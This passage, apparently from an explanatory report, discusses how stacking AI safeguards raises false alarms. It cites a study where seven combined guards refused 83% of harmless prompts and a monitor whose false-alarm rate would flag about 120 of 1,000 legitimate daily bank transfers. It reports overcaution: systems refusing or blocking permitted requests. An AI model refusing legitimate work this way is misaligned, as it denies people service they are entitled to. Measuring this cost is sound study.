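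Extra guards also add false alarms, because any one of them can stop a legitimate request. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards and predicted from their separate rates that the combination would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Even a single monitor with DART's average false-alarm rate would leave a bank that handles 1,000 legitimate transfers a day with about 120 to review.
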